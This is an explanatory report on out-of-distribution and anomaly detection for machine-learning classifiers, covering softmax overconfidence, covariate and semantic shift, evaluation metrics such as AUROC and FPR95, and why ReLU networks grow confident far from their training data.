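# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection for machine-learning classifiers

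## What does it mean for an input to lie outside the training distribution?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "fraudulent" or "legitimate" for a bank transaction. Machine learning builds such programs from labelled examples, called the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than those examples, so that a person or a fallback procedure can deal with them. It is needed because a classifier returns one of its classes for every input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The right response is to reject the selfies, but an ordinary classifier labels each one as a dish. The older field of anomaly detection looks for data points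 that differ markedly from the rest, whether or not a classifier is involved. Banks use it to find fraud and factories to find damaged products.

### From an image to a probability

A neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs receives each photograph as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. It passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The vector that reaches the final layer, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers long, holds the photograph's features. Training adjusts the weights until cats and dogs have different features. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each class. These sums are raw class scores called logits, which can be any number, positive or negative.

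The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes. If the logits are 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the two powers are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the output is 95% cat and 5% dog. Only the gap between the two logits affects the output, so logits of 1 and −2 also give 95% cat, even though both logits are lower.

Softmax probabilities sum to one across the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown a fox. The closest its output can come to "unknown" is an even split between cat and dog. An even split requires equal logits, and training on cats and dogs doesn't force the logits to be equal for foxes. If the logits differ by 2, the larger one gets a probability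 of 88%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

### One distribution for training and use

Training makes a classifier's average error small on the training examples, but users need it to be small on future inputs. Training can be relied on to achieve this only by assuming that the training data and future data are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Tamang and colleagues write this as an equality of joint distributions, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y its label. Under this assumption, a given classifier's average error on the training sample approaches its average error over the whole distribution as the number of examples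 grows. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

The assumption fails in ordinary ways. Someone compiling a set of handwritten characters may discard the illegible ones, even though some users' writing will be illegible. A model that predicts electricity demand from past weather and consumption becomes less accurate as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Cameras and lighting change too. Tamang and colleagues sort such cases into two groups. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the relation between input and label, so a dog in a raincoat against a dark background should still be labelled a dog. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, such as foxes.

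Most OOD research on image classifiers aims to detect semantic shift, since a good classifier should recognise the dog in the raincoat, not reject it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, even counts a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution. Under the equality above, that photograph is OOD if the training photographs were all sharp. The disagreement is about which inputs to reject, and that depends on the use. Yang, Zhou and colleagues mention medical imaging, where a model should perhaps reject anything that deviates from its training data, even if it belongs to a familiar class.

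### Density and support

A distribution over photographs is hard to picture, so this example uses one number per animal, its weight, instead of a photograph. Half the training animals are cats, whose weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.5 kg and a standard deviation of 1 kg. The other half are dogs, whose weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 kg and a standard deviation of 5 kg. The combined curve has a tall, narrow hump over 4.5 kg and a low, broad one over 20 kg. The height of the curve is the density, which is the probability per unit of volume around a point, or per unit of length when the data lie on a line. The density at 4.5 kg is about 0.20 per kilogram, so a 100-gram range there contains about 2% of all the animals. The density at 8 kg, between the humps, is about 0.003 per kilogram.

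The support is the region in which the distribution can produce data. If a distribution of animal weights is flat between 2 and 40 kg and zero elsewhere, its support is that interval, and a 200 kg animal lies outside it. A bell curve never reaches zero, so its support is the whole line and no point lies outside it. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, therefore define an anomaly as a point where the density of normal data is at or below some threshold. They also assume, as most methods do, that the points above the threshold fill a small, bounded region. A bell curve satisfies this assumption, with about 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre.

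A Maine Coon, a large breed of cat, that weighs 8 kg lies in the low-density valley and is an outlier, but it is still ID because the training distribution occasionally produces such cats. A 5 kg fox is OOD because the training distribution contains no foxes, even though the density at its weight is about 0.18, some 66 times as high as at the Maine Coon's. The density measures only how rare a weight is, not whether the animal comes from the training distribution. An OOD input can therefore have a weight that is common among ID data, and then no rule based on weight alone will detect it.

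A photograph contains more information than a weight, but the extra numbers do not automatically help. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog with fur like a certain cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than different breeds of cat are to each other. Telling cats from dogs requires features that respond to details such as whiskers and slit pupils.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter definition of OOD, which requires some region to contain practically all of the new distribution and practically none of the old one. They apply it to pairs of input and label. The 5 kg fox meets this definition because no training pair has the label "fox", whatever the weight. But a detector receives only the weight, so an input can meet the definition and still be impossible to detect.

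### Why there are so many names

The field has several names because separate communities built it. Statisticians formally defined "discordant observations" in the 19th century, according to Ruff and colleagues, and early researchers mostly looked for such points in order to discard them. In the 1990s engineers turned to neural networks trained only on normal data. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck applied the idea to helicopter gearboxes in 1995, and others applied it to electric motors, where examples of failure are scarce. Moya and Hush named the approach "one-class classification" in 1996. The deep-learning literature on OOD detection starts with Hendrycks and Gimpel, who in October 2016 proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline detector, along with standard tests for comparing other detectors against it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, when Hendrycks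 and Gimpel's paper appeared at a conference. By 2023 Zhang and colleagues could compare nearly 40 methods.

The tasks differ mainly in the data they assume.

| Task | Data at hand | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | One collection, with the outliers already in it | Pick out the members that differ from the majority |
| Anomaly detection | Mostly normal examples, perhaps with some anomalies among them | Flag new inputs that depart from normal |
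| Novelty detection | Normal examples only | Flag new inputs of an unfamiliar kind |
| Open-set recognition | Normal examples with class labels | Classify the known classes, reject unknown ones |
| OOD detection | Usually normal examples with class labels, sometimes extra examples of outliers | Reject OOD inputs without harming classification |

The table distinguishes anomaly detection from novelty detection as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) do in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, though they acknowledge that people use the terms interchangeably. Ruff and colleagues describe another convention, which classifies a point by where it comes from. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly created breed is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because they consider the methods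 for finding all three essentially the same. From here on, this report uses "anomaly" and "outlier" as synonyms for a data point that departs markedly from the rest. Such a point may be ID.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are harder to separate. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back four, while OOD researchers usually train on a whole dataset and take their OOD inputs from another. Open-set researchers also discourage training on additional data. Zhang and colleagues think the two fields have the same goal and complain that they develop and compare methods separately, on different benchmarks.

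### The three parts of a detector

A detector consists of a description of normal data, an anomaly score and a threshold, whether it tests a single input, a value in its context or a whole batch. For the animals on the scale, the description is the curve with two humps. A convenient score is minus the natural logarithm of the density, so more unusual weights score higher. The fox scores 1.7 and the Maine Coon 5.9. A threshold of 4.6 accepts about 95% of the training distribution.

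This detector wrongly rejects the Maine Coon, which the classifier could have handled, and wrongly accepts the fox. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because the fox has the lower score, so any threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the Maine Coon. Fixing it requires a different description of normal data or a different score, such as one based on muzzle shape. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the trained classifier also serves as the description of normal data, and the score is the negative of its largest softmax probability.

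### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers compute scores for inputs whose origin they know. Here are ten, five of each kind:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. For example, five inputs of each kind make 25 pairs. The OOD input with score 4 outscores three ID inputs, those with scores 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 outscore all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A tied pair would count as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

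FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, reaching 95% requires accepting all five, which puts the threshold just above 8. The OOD inputs with scores 4, 6 and 7 fall below it, so FPR95 is 60%.

The high FPR95 is mostly due to the ID input with score 8. If its score were 5.5, FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.84 to 0.92. Even in real tests, which use thousands of inputs, FPR95 depends heavily on the highest-scoring few percent of the ID data, so two detectors with similar AUROC can have quite different FPR95. Neither measure accounts for how often OOD inputs occur in practice.

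Papers disagree about which class to call "positive", and the choice changes FPR95. The definition above, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both use, treats ID as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the table, catching all five OOD inputs requires a threshold of 4, which also flags the ID inputs with scores 5 and 8, so this version of FPR95 is 40% for the same scores. AUROC is 0.84 either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

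The choice of positive class can change even between versions of the same benchmark. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counted ID as positive, but version 1.5, published a year later, counted OOD as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD positive but sets the threshold where 95% of the ID data are classified correctly. Readers therefore have to check which class the 95% refers to before comparing two published FPR95 values.

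## What kinds of unusual input are there, and how do tables differ from images?

AUROC and FPR95 summarise how well a detector separates unusual inputs from normal ones. But inputs can be unusual in different ways, and a detector that finds one kind may miss another. These differences are easiest to see in tabular data, where a reader can check each value.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

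These ten rows come from an invented table of noon readings at a German weather station:

| Date | Temperature (°C) | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 2.1 | snow |
| 15 January | 24.3 | none |
| 20 April | 17.0 | snow |
| 12 July | 24.3 | none |
| 13 July | 71.2 | none |
| 2 October | 14.2 | rain |
| 3 October | 14.2 | none |
| 4 October | 14.2 | none |
| 5 October | 14.2 | rain |
| 6 October | 12.8 | rain |

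*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of anomaly, and the table contains all of them. A point anomaly is a single observation that is unusual compared with all the data. The 71.2 °C on 13 July is a point anomaly because it is far above every other temperature, whatever the date. A reading of 71.2 °F would be ordinary in summer, so perhaps someone entered the temperature in the wrong unit.

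A contextual anomaly is unusual only given its circumstances, such as season or location. The station measured 24.3 °C on both 15 January and 12 July, and only the January reading is strange. Chandola and colleagues divide the columns of such a table into contextual and behavioural ones. Here the date is contextual, and the temperature and precipitation are behavioural. The analyst has to choose the context, and that choice affects which rows are flagged. A bank, for example, can compare a card payment with the same customer's earlier payments or with other customers' payments at the same location.

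A collective anomaly is a group of observations that are unusual together, though each looks normal on its own. A temperature of 14.2 °C is normal for October, but four identical readings in a row suggest that the sensor is stuck. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2022), in *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection*, call this a typical case. Another example, from Braei and Wagner (2020), in *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-Series*, is a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week, though such withdrawals are normally occasional.

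Collective anomalies can occur only in data whose rows are related, here by date. If someone deleted the dates and shuffled the rows, 14.2 °C would just be a common temperature. Braei and Wagner give a similar example of an engine whose temperature is between 30 and 35 °C for seven readings and between 85 and 89 °C for the next five. The temperature jumps by 50 degrees within ten minutes, but if the order of the readings is ignored, they form two ordinary groups.

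### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

The snow on 20 April is a different problem. Snow and temperatures around 17 °C are both common at the station over a year, but they do not occur together. Suppose that it snows on 5% of days and that the noon temperature is between 16 and 18 °C on 6% of days. If the two columns were unrelated, snow would fall on a day with that noon temperature 0.3% of the time, or about once a year. A detector that describes each column separately would therefore treat snow at 17 °C as uncommon, when it should never happen.

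Chandola and colleagues' definition of a point anomaly covers both this row and the 71.2 °C reading, since each stands out from all the other rows. Foorthuis's *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) separates them. It sorts anomalies into nine basic types according to whether one column is enough to reveal the anomaly or several are needed together, whether those columns are numerical, categorical or mixed, and whether the anomaly is a single row or a group. A person who is 182 cm tall and weighs 53 kg is an unusual combination of two numbers, neither of which is extreme. A dog whose record reads "male", "puppy" and "pregnant" is an unusual combination of three categories.

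In the shorter *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021), Foorthuis treats contextual anomalies as a special case of such combinations, in which the analyst has named some columns as the context. If the analyst treats the date as an ordinary column, 24.3 °C on 15 January is just an unusual pair of date and temperature.

A single value can also be unusual without being especially high or low. The 8 kg Maine Coon from the previous section is heavy for a cat, but its weight is in the middle of the range for cats and dogs together. Foorthuis calls this an isolated intermediate value and notes that traditional tests, which look for extremes, often miss it.

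### Covariate shift and semantic shift

For classifiers, the main distinction is between covariate shift and semantic shift, as described in the previous section. Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, P(X), but not the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a car stays the same.

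Researchers often study covariate shift with variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses three of them. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet objects as sketches, paintings and cartoons. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of photographs that tests whether a classifier depends on quirks of the original collection.

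*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates semantic shift with a cat-dog classifier that is given an airplane. Both possible labels are wrong, whereas under covariate shift the classifier can still be right.

Papers define semantic shift differently. *COOkeD* (2025) describes it as a change in P(Y) that introduces new classes, while Tamang and colleagues describe it as a change in the relation between input and label. The second definition also covers concept shift, in which the meaning of an existing label changes, for example because doctors revise the criteria for a disease. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, in which case a detector that only models normal inputs will miss it.

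Some distribution shifts do not make any individual input unusual. If an animal shelter starts to take in mostly cats, each new photograph may still resemble the training data, and only a test on a whole batch can reveal the change.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs barely resemble it. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox is near-OOD and an airplane is far-OOD. In a common benchmark, the training data is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain photographs of objects and animals. The far-OOD images include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

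Researchers define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues chose near-OOD datasets that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD datasets that also have an obviously different style. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains near and far as distances in feature space. Because ImageNet's classes are so varied, its benchmark splits datasets by how hard they are to detect, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Under that definition, near-OOD inputs are harder to detect by construction, so a detector's lower score on them doesn't show that they resemble the training data more closely.

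Unusual input is sometimes easier to detect when it resembles normal input. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks. They then tested detectors on photographs with ink on the skin, which is a covariate shift. One detector, which measures distances in feature space, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though red is closer to the colour of the lesions. They attribute this to colour differences lying mostly along directions in which the features of normal images already vary a lot, since many such detectors give those directions little weight.

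### Columns have meanings, pixels mostly do not

A column in a table usually has a name and a unit, and often natural limits. A percentage of a whole cannot exceed 100, and an age cannot be negative. An analyst can therefore use the column values to explain what is wrong with an outlier, such as "snow at 17 °C", and someone who knows the subject can check the explanation.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A bright pixel may belong to a white cat, a wall or a cloud. In most images the anomaly is a region, such as a scratch on a product or an unexpected object, although Foorthuis mentions satellite images in which a single pixel can be an anomaly.

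Distances between raw images are also a poor guide to how much their content differs. Consider a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 255. If stronger light raises every pixel by 20, the Euclidean distance between the two images is √(10,000 × 20²) = 2,000. If instead a new object covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each by 150, the distance is √(100 × 150²) = 1,500. The lighting change produces the larger distance, even if the object is what matters, such as a knife in a luggage scan.

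To measure the distance between table rows, the analyst has to choose a scale for each column and a way to compare categories. Recording weights in grams instead of kilograms makes every difference in that column 1,000 times as large, and nothing in the data determines how far "rain" is from "snow". These choices can be difficult, but at least they concern variables the analyst understands.

### Low-level and semantic anomalies

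For images, most detectors compare features or logits instead of pixels. That helps only if the features reflect what the image shows. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, distinguish low-level properties, such as texture or traces of compression, from semantic ones, such as which object is in the picture. If the training data contain only one furry animal, a classifier can recognise it by its fur and ignore its shape. It may then be very accurate in ordinary tests but still mistake another furry animal for the familiar one.

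Many benchmarks do not reveal this weakness. Researchers often trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used noise, scenes or house numbers as OOD inputs. Ahmed and Courville point out that low-level statistics are enough to tell these inputs from CIFAR-10 images, and they found that very simple methods did reasonably well. They recommend leaving one class out of training and using it as the anomaly, so that normal and anomalous images come from the same collection. A harder version uses similar classes, such as six kinds of spider.

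The task determines which properties count as semantic. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a room classifier, but an object classifier should recognise the bed. Ahmed and Courville therefore consider OOD detection too vague a problem until someone specifies the task.

### What should a detector reject?

The disagreement in the previous section over the blurred dog is part of a wider dispute about which inputs a detector should reject. The table below compares three positions for a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs.

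| Input and the classifier's answer | Reject anything from another distribution | Reject only unseen classes | Reject whatever the classifier gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | accept | accept | reject |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "dog" | reject | accept | accept |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "cat" | reject | accept | reject |
| Photograph of a fox, labelled "dog" | reject | reject | reject |

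Ahmed and Courville want detectors to flag only semantic changes, and *COOkeD* adopts the same rule. But many classifiers mislabel images from a new camera or in a new style, such as sketches, and a detector that follows this rule accepts those images with their wrong labels.

In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) argue for detecting many kinds of shift, because raising a warning may be easier than making a classifier robust, and because some inputs, such as a photograph of a dog next to a cat, have no single correct label. A company may also want to identify computer-generated images even if its classifier labels them correctly. Their benchmark covers new classes, corrupted images, synthetic images, images with several labels, and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. ViM, a detector that combines features and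 logits, had an AUROC of 0.96 on new classes with one network, but only 0.61 on synthetic images and 0.57 on adversarial ones. A high score on new classes is therefore weak evidence that a detector will notice other changes.

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose to reject exactly those inputs that the deployed classifier gets wrong. These include every input from an unseen class, since the classifier has no correct label for it. A sketch of a dog should be rejected only if the classifier mislabels it. The other two targets correspond to extreme assumptions about the classifier. Rejecting every input with covariate shift makes sense if the classifier gets them all wrong, and accepting every one makes sense if it gets them all right.

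Which detector looks best depends on whether the goal is to catch misclassified inputs or unseen classes. Averly and Chao found that Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline often beat more advanced methods at catching misclassified images from known classes, but the best methods for unseen classes were not consistently the same ones. *TrustLoRA* (2025) trains classifiers to reject both unseen classes and misclassified inputs with covariate shift, and *OODBench* (2026) describes a general move in OOD research from finding new classes to finding failures.

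Averly and Chao's target seems the best of the three for protecting a classifier, because wrong answers cause the harm. With this target, however, the correct decision for an input can change whenever someone retrains the classifier, and a description of the training inputs alone does not show where the classifier makes mistakes. It is also the wrong target for someone who wants to find a faulty camera before it causes errors.

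### What a detector has to know about normal data

Even for a point anomaly in one column, the verdict depends on the description of normal data. Olteanu and colleagues consider a quantity whose true value is 100, with measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, a reading of 105 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million measurements. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but makes large errors more common, it occurs about once in 2,400. The other kinds of unusual input require the detector to know more than the spread of one column:

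| Kind | Example | What the description of normal data must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Point anomaly in one column | 71.2 °C at noon | The usual values of that column |
| Unusual combination of columns | Snow at 17 °C | Which values occur together |
| Contextual anomaly | 24.3 °C in January | The usual values in each context, which a conditional model provides |
| Collective anomaly | Four identical readings in a row | How related rows vary together |
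| Covariate shift | Night-time images | The usual style and quality of inputs, or the make-up of whole batches if the shift is slight |
| Semantic shift, far-OOD | Airplane given to a cat-dog classifier | Often only low-level properties such as colour and texture |
| Semantic shift, near-OOD | Fox given to a cat-dog classifier | Details that distinguish known classes from similar unknown ones |
| Classifier error | Sketch of a dog labelled "cat" | Which inputs the classifier gets right |

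## Why do classifiers become unreliable away from their training data?

A classifier's training loss depends only on its outputs for the training examples. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, averaged over those examples. A photograph of a cat has a loss of 0.05 if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 95%, and 3.0 if it gives "cat" 5%. If the training examples include no foxes, the loss is the same whatever the classifier outputs for a fox. Training still affects that output, because the same weights process every input, but it does not correct the output if it is unreasonable.

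Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, demonstrate this on a simpler task, learning the curve x² from points between −3 and 3. Their main example is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. With a single input, the network's output is a line made of straight pieces, and training sets where the bends go. Going from 5 training points to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends were better placed. Beyond the last bend, the last straight piece continues forever. Its slope near x = 3 is about 6, so at x = 6 the network outputs roughly 27 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, was trained on the same data and also fitted the training range almost exactly, but it flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The difference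 therefore comes from the type of unit.

### Why confidence approaches 100%

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction.

1. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the same units stay on, every layer computes only weighted sums, so the logits are an affine function of the input, meaning fixed weights times the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own affine function. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.
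2. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor t produces a ray that starts at the origin. The ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some t it stays in one region for good.
3. In that region the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights for class k and a_k is a constant. The difference between two logits is then a straight line in t. Unless the largest slope is tied, one logit pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

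Suppose a classifier has two classes, its training data end near t = 4, and the difference between its logits beyond that point is 0.5t − 1. Extending the same line back to t = 2 gives each class a probability of 0.5.

| t | Logit difference | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 20 | 9 | 99.99% |

The classifier is more confident at t = 20, where it has no training examples, than anywhere in its training data. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would accept this input. Dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature, only moves the problem to larger t. With a temperature of 10, confidence reaches 99.99% at t = 182 instead of t = 20.

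The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The condition fails in a region where every unit of some layer is off, because the logits are then constant. Rocha and colleagues saw something similar in one of 15 small networks built from GELUs, a smooth variant of the ReLU. That network's output went flat on one side, while the outputs of the other 14 grew without limit on both sides.

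To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%, which it always did. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

### A classifier that becomes unsure with distance

Some classifiers avoid overconfidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial-basis networks, in which each training point x_l adds a weight times exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) to each class's logit for an input x. This term shrinks rapidly as x moves away from x_l, so far from all training points every logit is close to zero and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

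They also derive how far an input must be from the training data to guarantee nearly equal class probabilities. For example, if there are two classes, γ = 1, and the absolute differences between their weights add up to 10, both probabilities are within one percentage point of 50% for any input at least 2.5 away from every training point. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

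### Training for low confidence on noise

Their remedy was to train the network on noise as well. Half of each batch consisted of ordinary images and half of noise images, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. An extra loss term penalised high confidence on the noise. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible, and then penalised its confidence on the altered image.

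The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, 10% is the lowest possible value.

| Test images | Standard training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

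Training on noise hardly changed the classification error. Confidence fell substantially on house numbers, even though the network had never trained on them, but did not change on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case. Training on noise evidently does little to lower confidence on unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published the same year, trains on real images from other datasets instead.

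The theorem still applies after this training because the trained model remains a ReLU network. On CIFAR-10, the stronger version raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 the median factor stayed at 9.9.

### One extreme column is enough

Hein and colleagues scaled the whole input, but in tabular data a single extreme value is more common. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the theorem to this case, partly to explain why uncertainty measures had missed unusual groups of patients in earlier tests. If one column's value grows without limit and every column affects every logit in the final region, the class probabilities converge to fixed values. If that column also has a different weight for each class, one probability converges to 100%.

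Ulmer and Cinà proved the same convergence for several other measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest for an even split. It also holds for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions of one network while randomly switching off some of its units. The fixed level can be confident or uncertain. If one member of a two-network ensemble tends to 100% "cat" and the other to 100% "dog", the average tends to an even split, which correctly indicates uncertainty. If both tend to "cat", the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network. The training data do not determine which of these happens. In their synthetic example, wide areas of constant certainty were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

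The proof does not cover categorical columns, because their values cannot grow. It also assumes that every column affects every logit in the final region, which is false when the boundary between two classes runs parallel to a column's axis. About 6.3% of the points in one of the paper's plots violated this assumption.

When time is one of a classifier's inputs, its values keep growing past the range seen in training. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict a patient's stage of disease from a brain scan, the date and the patient's earlier records. They proved that ReLU classifiers become overconfident when they predict far into the future. Their remedy replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a probability distribution over weights and averages the resulting predictions, which provably reduces the overconfidence.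 They trained on scans from 2005 to 2008, and the remedy substantially improved predictions for scans from 2016 to 2025, although that test had only 103 observations.

### Changing the architecture

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds an extra class for OOD inputs. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with only positive weights, so it eventually overtakes the ordinary logits as the features grow. For example, with one feature g, the ordinary logit might be 2g and the extra logit 0.1g² − 5. At g = 5 the ordinary class wins because its logit is 10 and the extra logit is −2.5, but at g = 50 the extra class wins with a logit of 245 against 100. Rashid and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, scaling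 up almost any input far enough makes the extra class win, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

When tested on noise images multiplied by 10,000, standard networks accepted practically all of them as in-distribution, with an FPR95 of 99% to 100%. The new method had an FPR95 of 0% for all five training datasets. Outlier Exposure mostly failed, with values between 57% and 100%.

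The squares made little difference on more realistic OOD images. For CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over six test sets was 51.1% with standard training, 6.0% with the new method, and 5.7% with an extra class but no squares. Both models with an extra class were trained on 300,000 miscellaneous images as examples of OOD input, which seems to account for the improvement. The guarantee for far-away inputs is useful, but it doesn't address the separate problem of recognising a fox.

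Layer normalisation, which many networks already use, is a partial safeguard. It subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values does not change the output. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits after such a layer stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 100%. It can still be very high, since a logit difference of 9 gives 99.99%. Batch normalisation does not provide this safeguard because it rescales by constants from the training data.

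Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation keeps an infinitely wide network's output bounded for all inputs. They then trained ordinary networks to predict a numerical target, rather than a class, for small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the network explained 31% of the variation in the target without layer normalisation and 50% with it, although the two were nearly equal on small proteins. A bounded output was more accurate here, but it would be less accurate if the true relation kept rising beyond the training data.

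### Drift towards the best constant guess

Image and text classifiers are often least confident on the strangest inputs, although the reasoning above suggests they should be most confident there. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become more OOD, and that this constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data, so a cat-dog classifier trained on equal numbers of both would drift towards 50% each. This would help explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline works at all.

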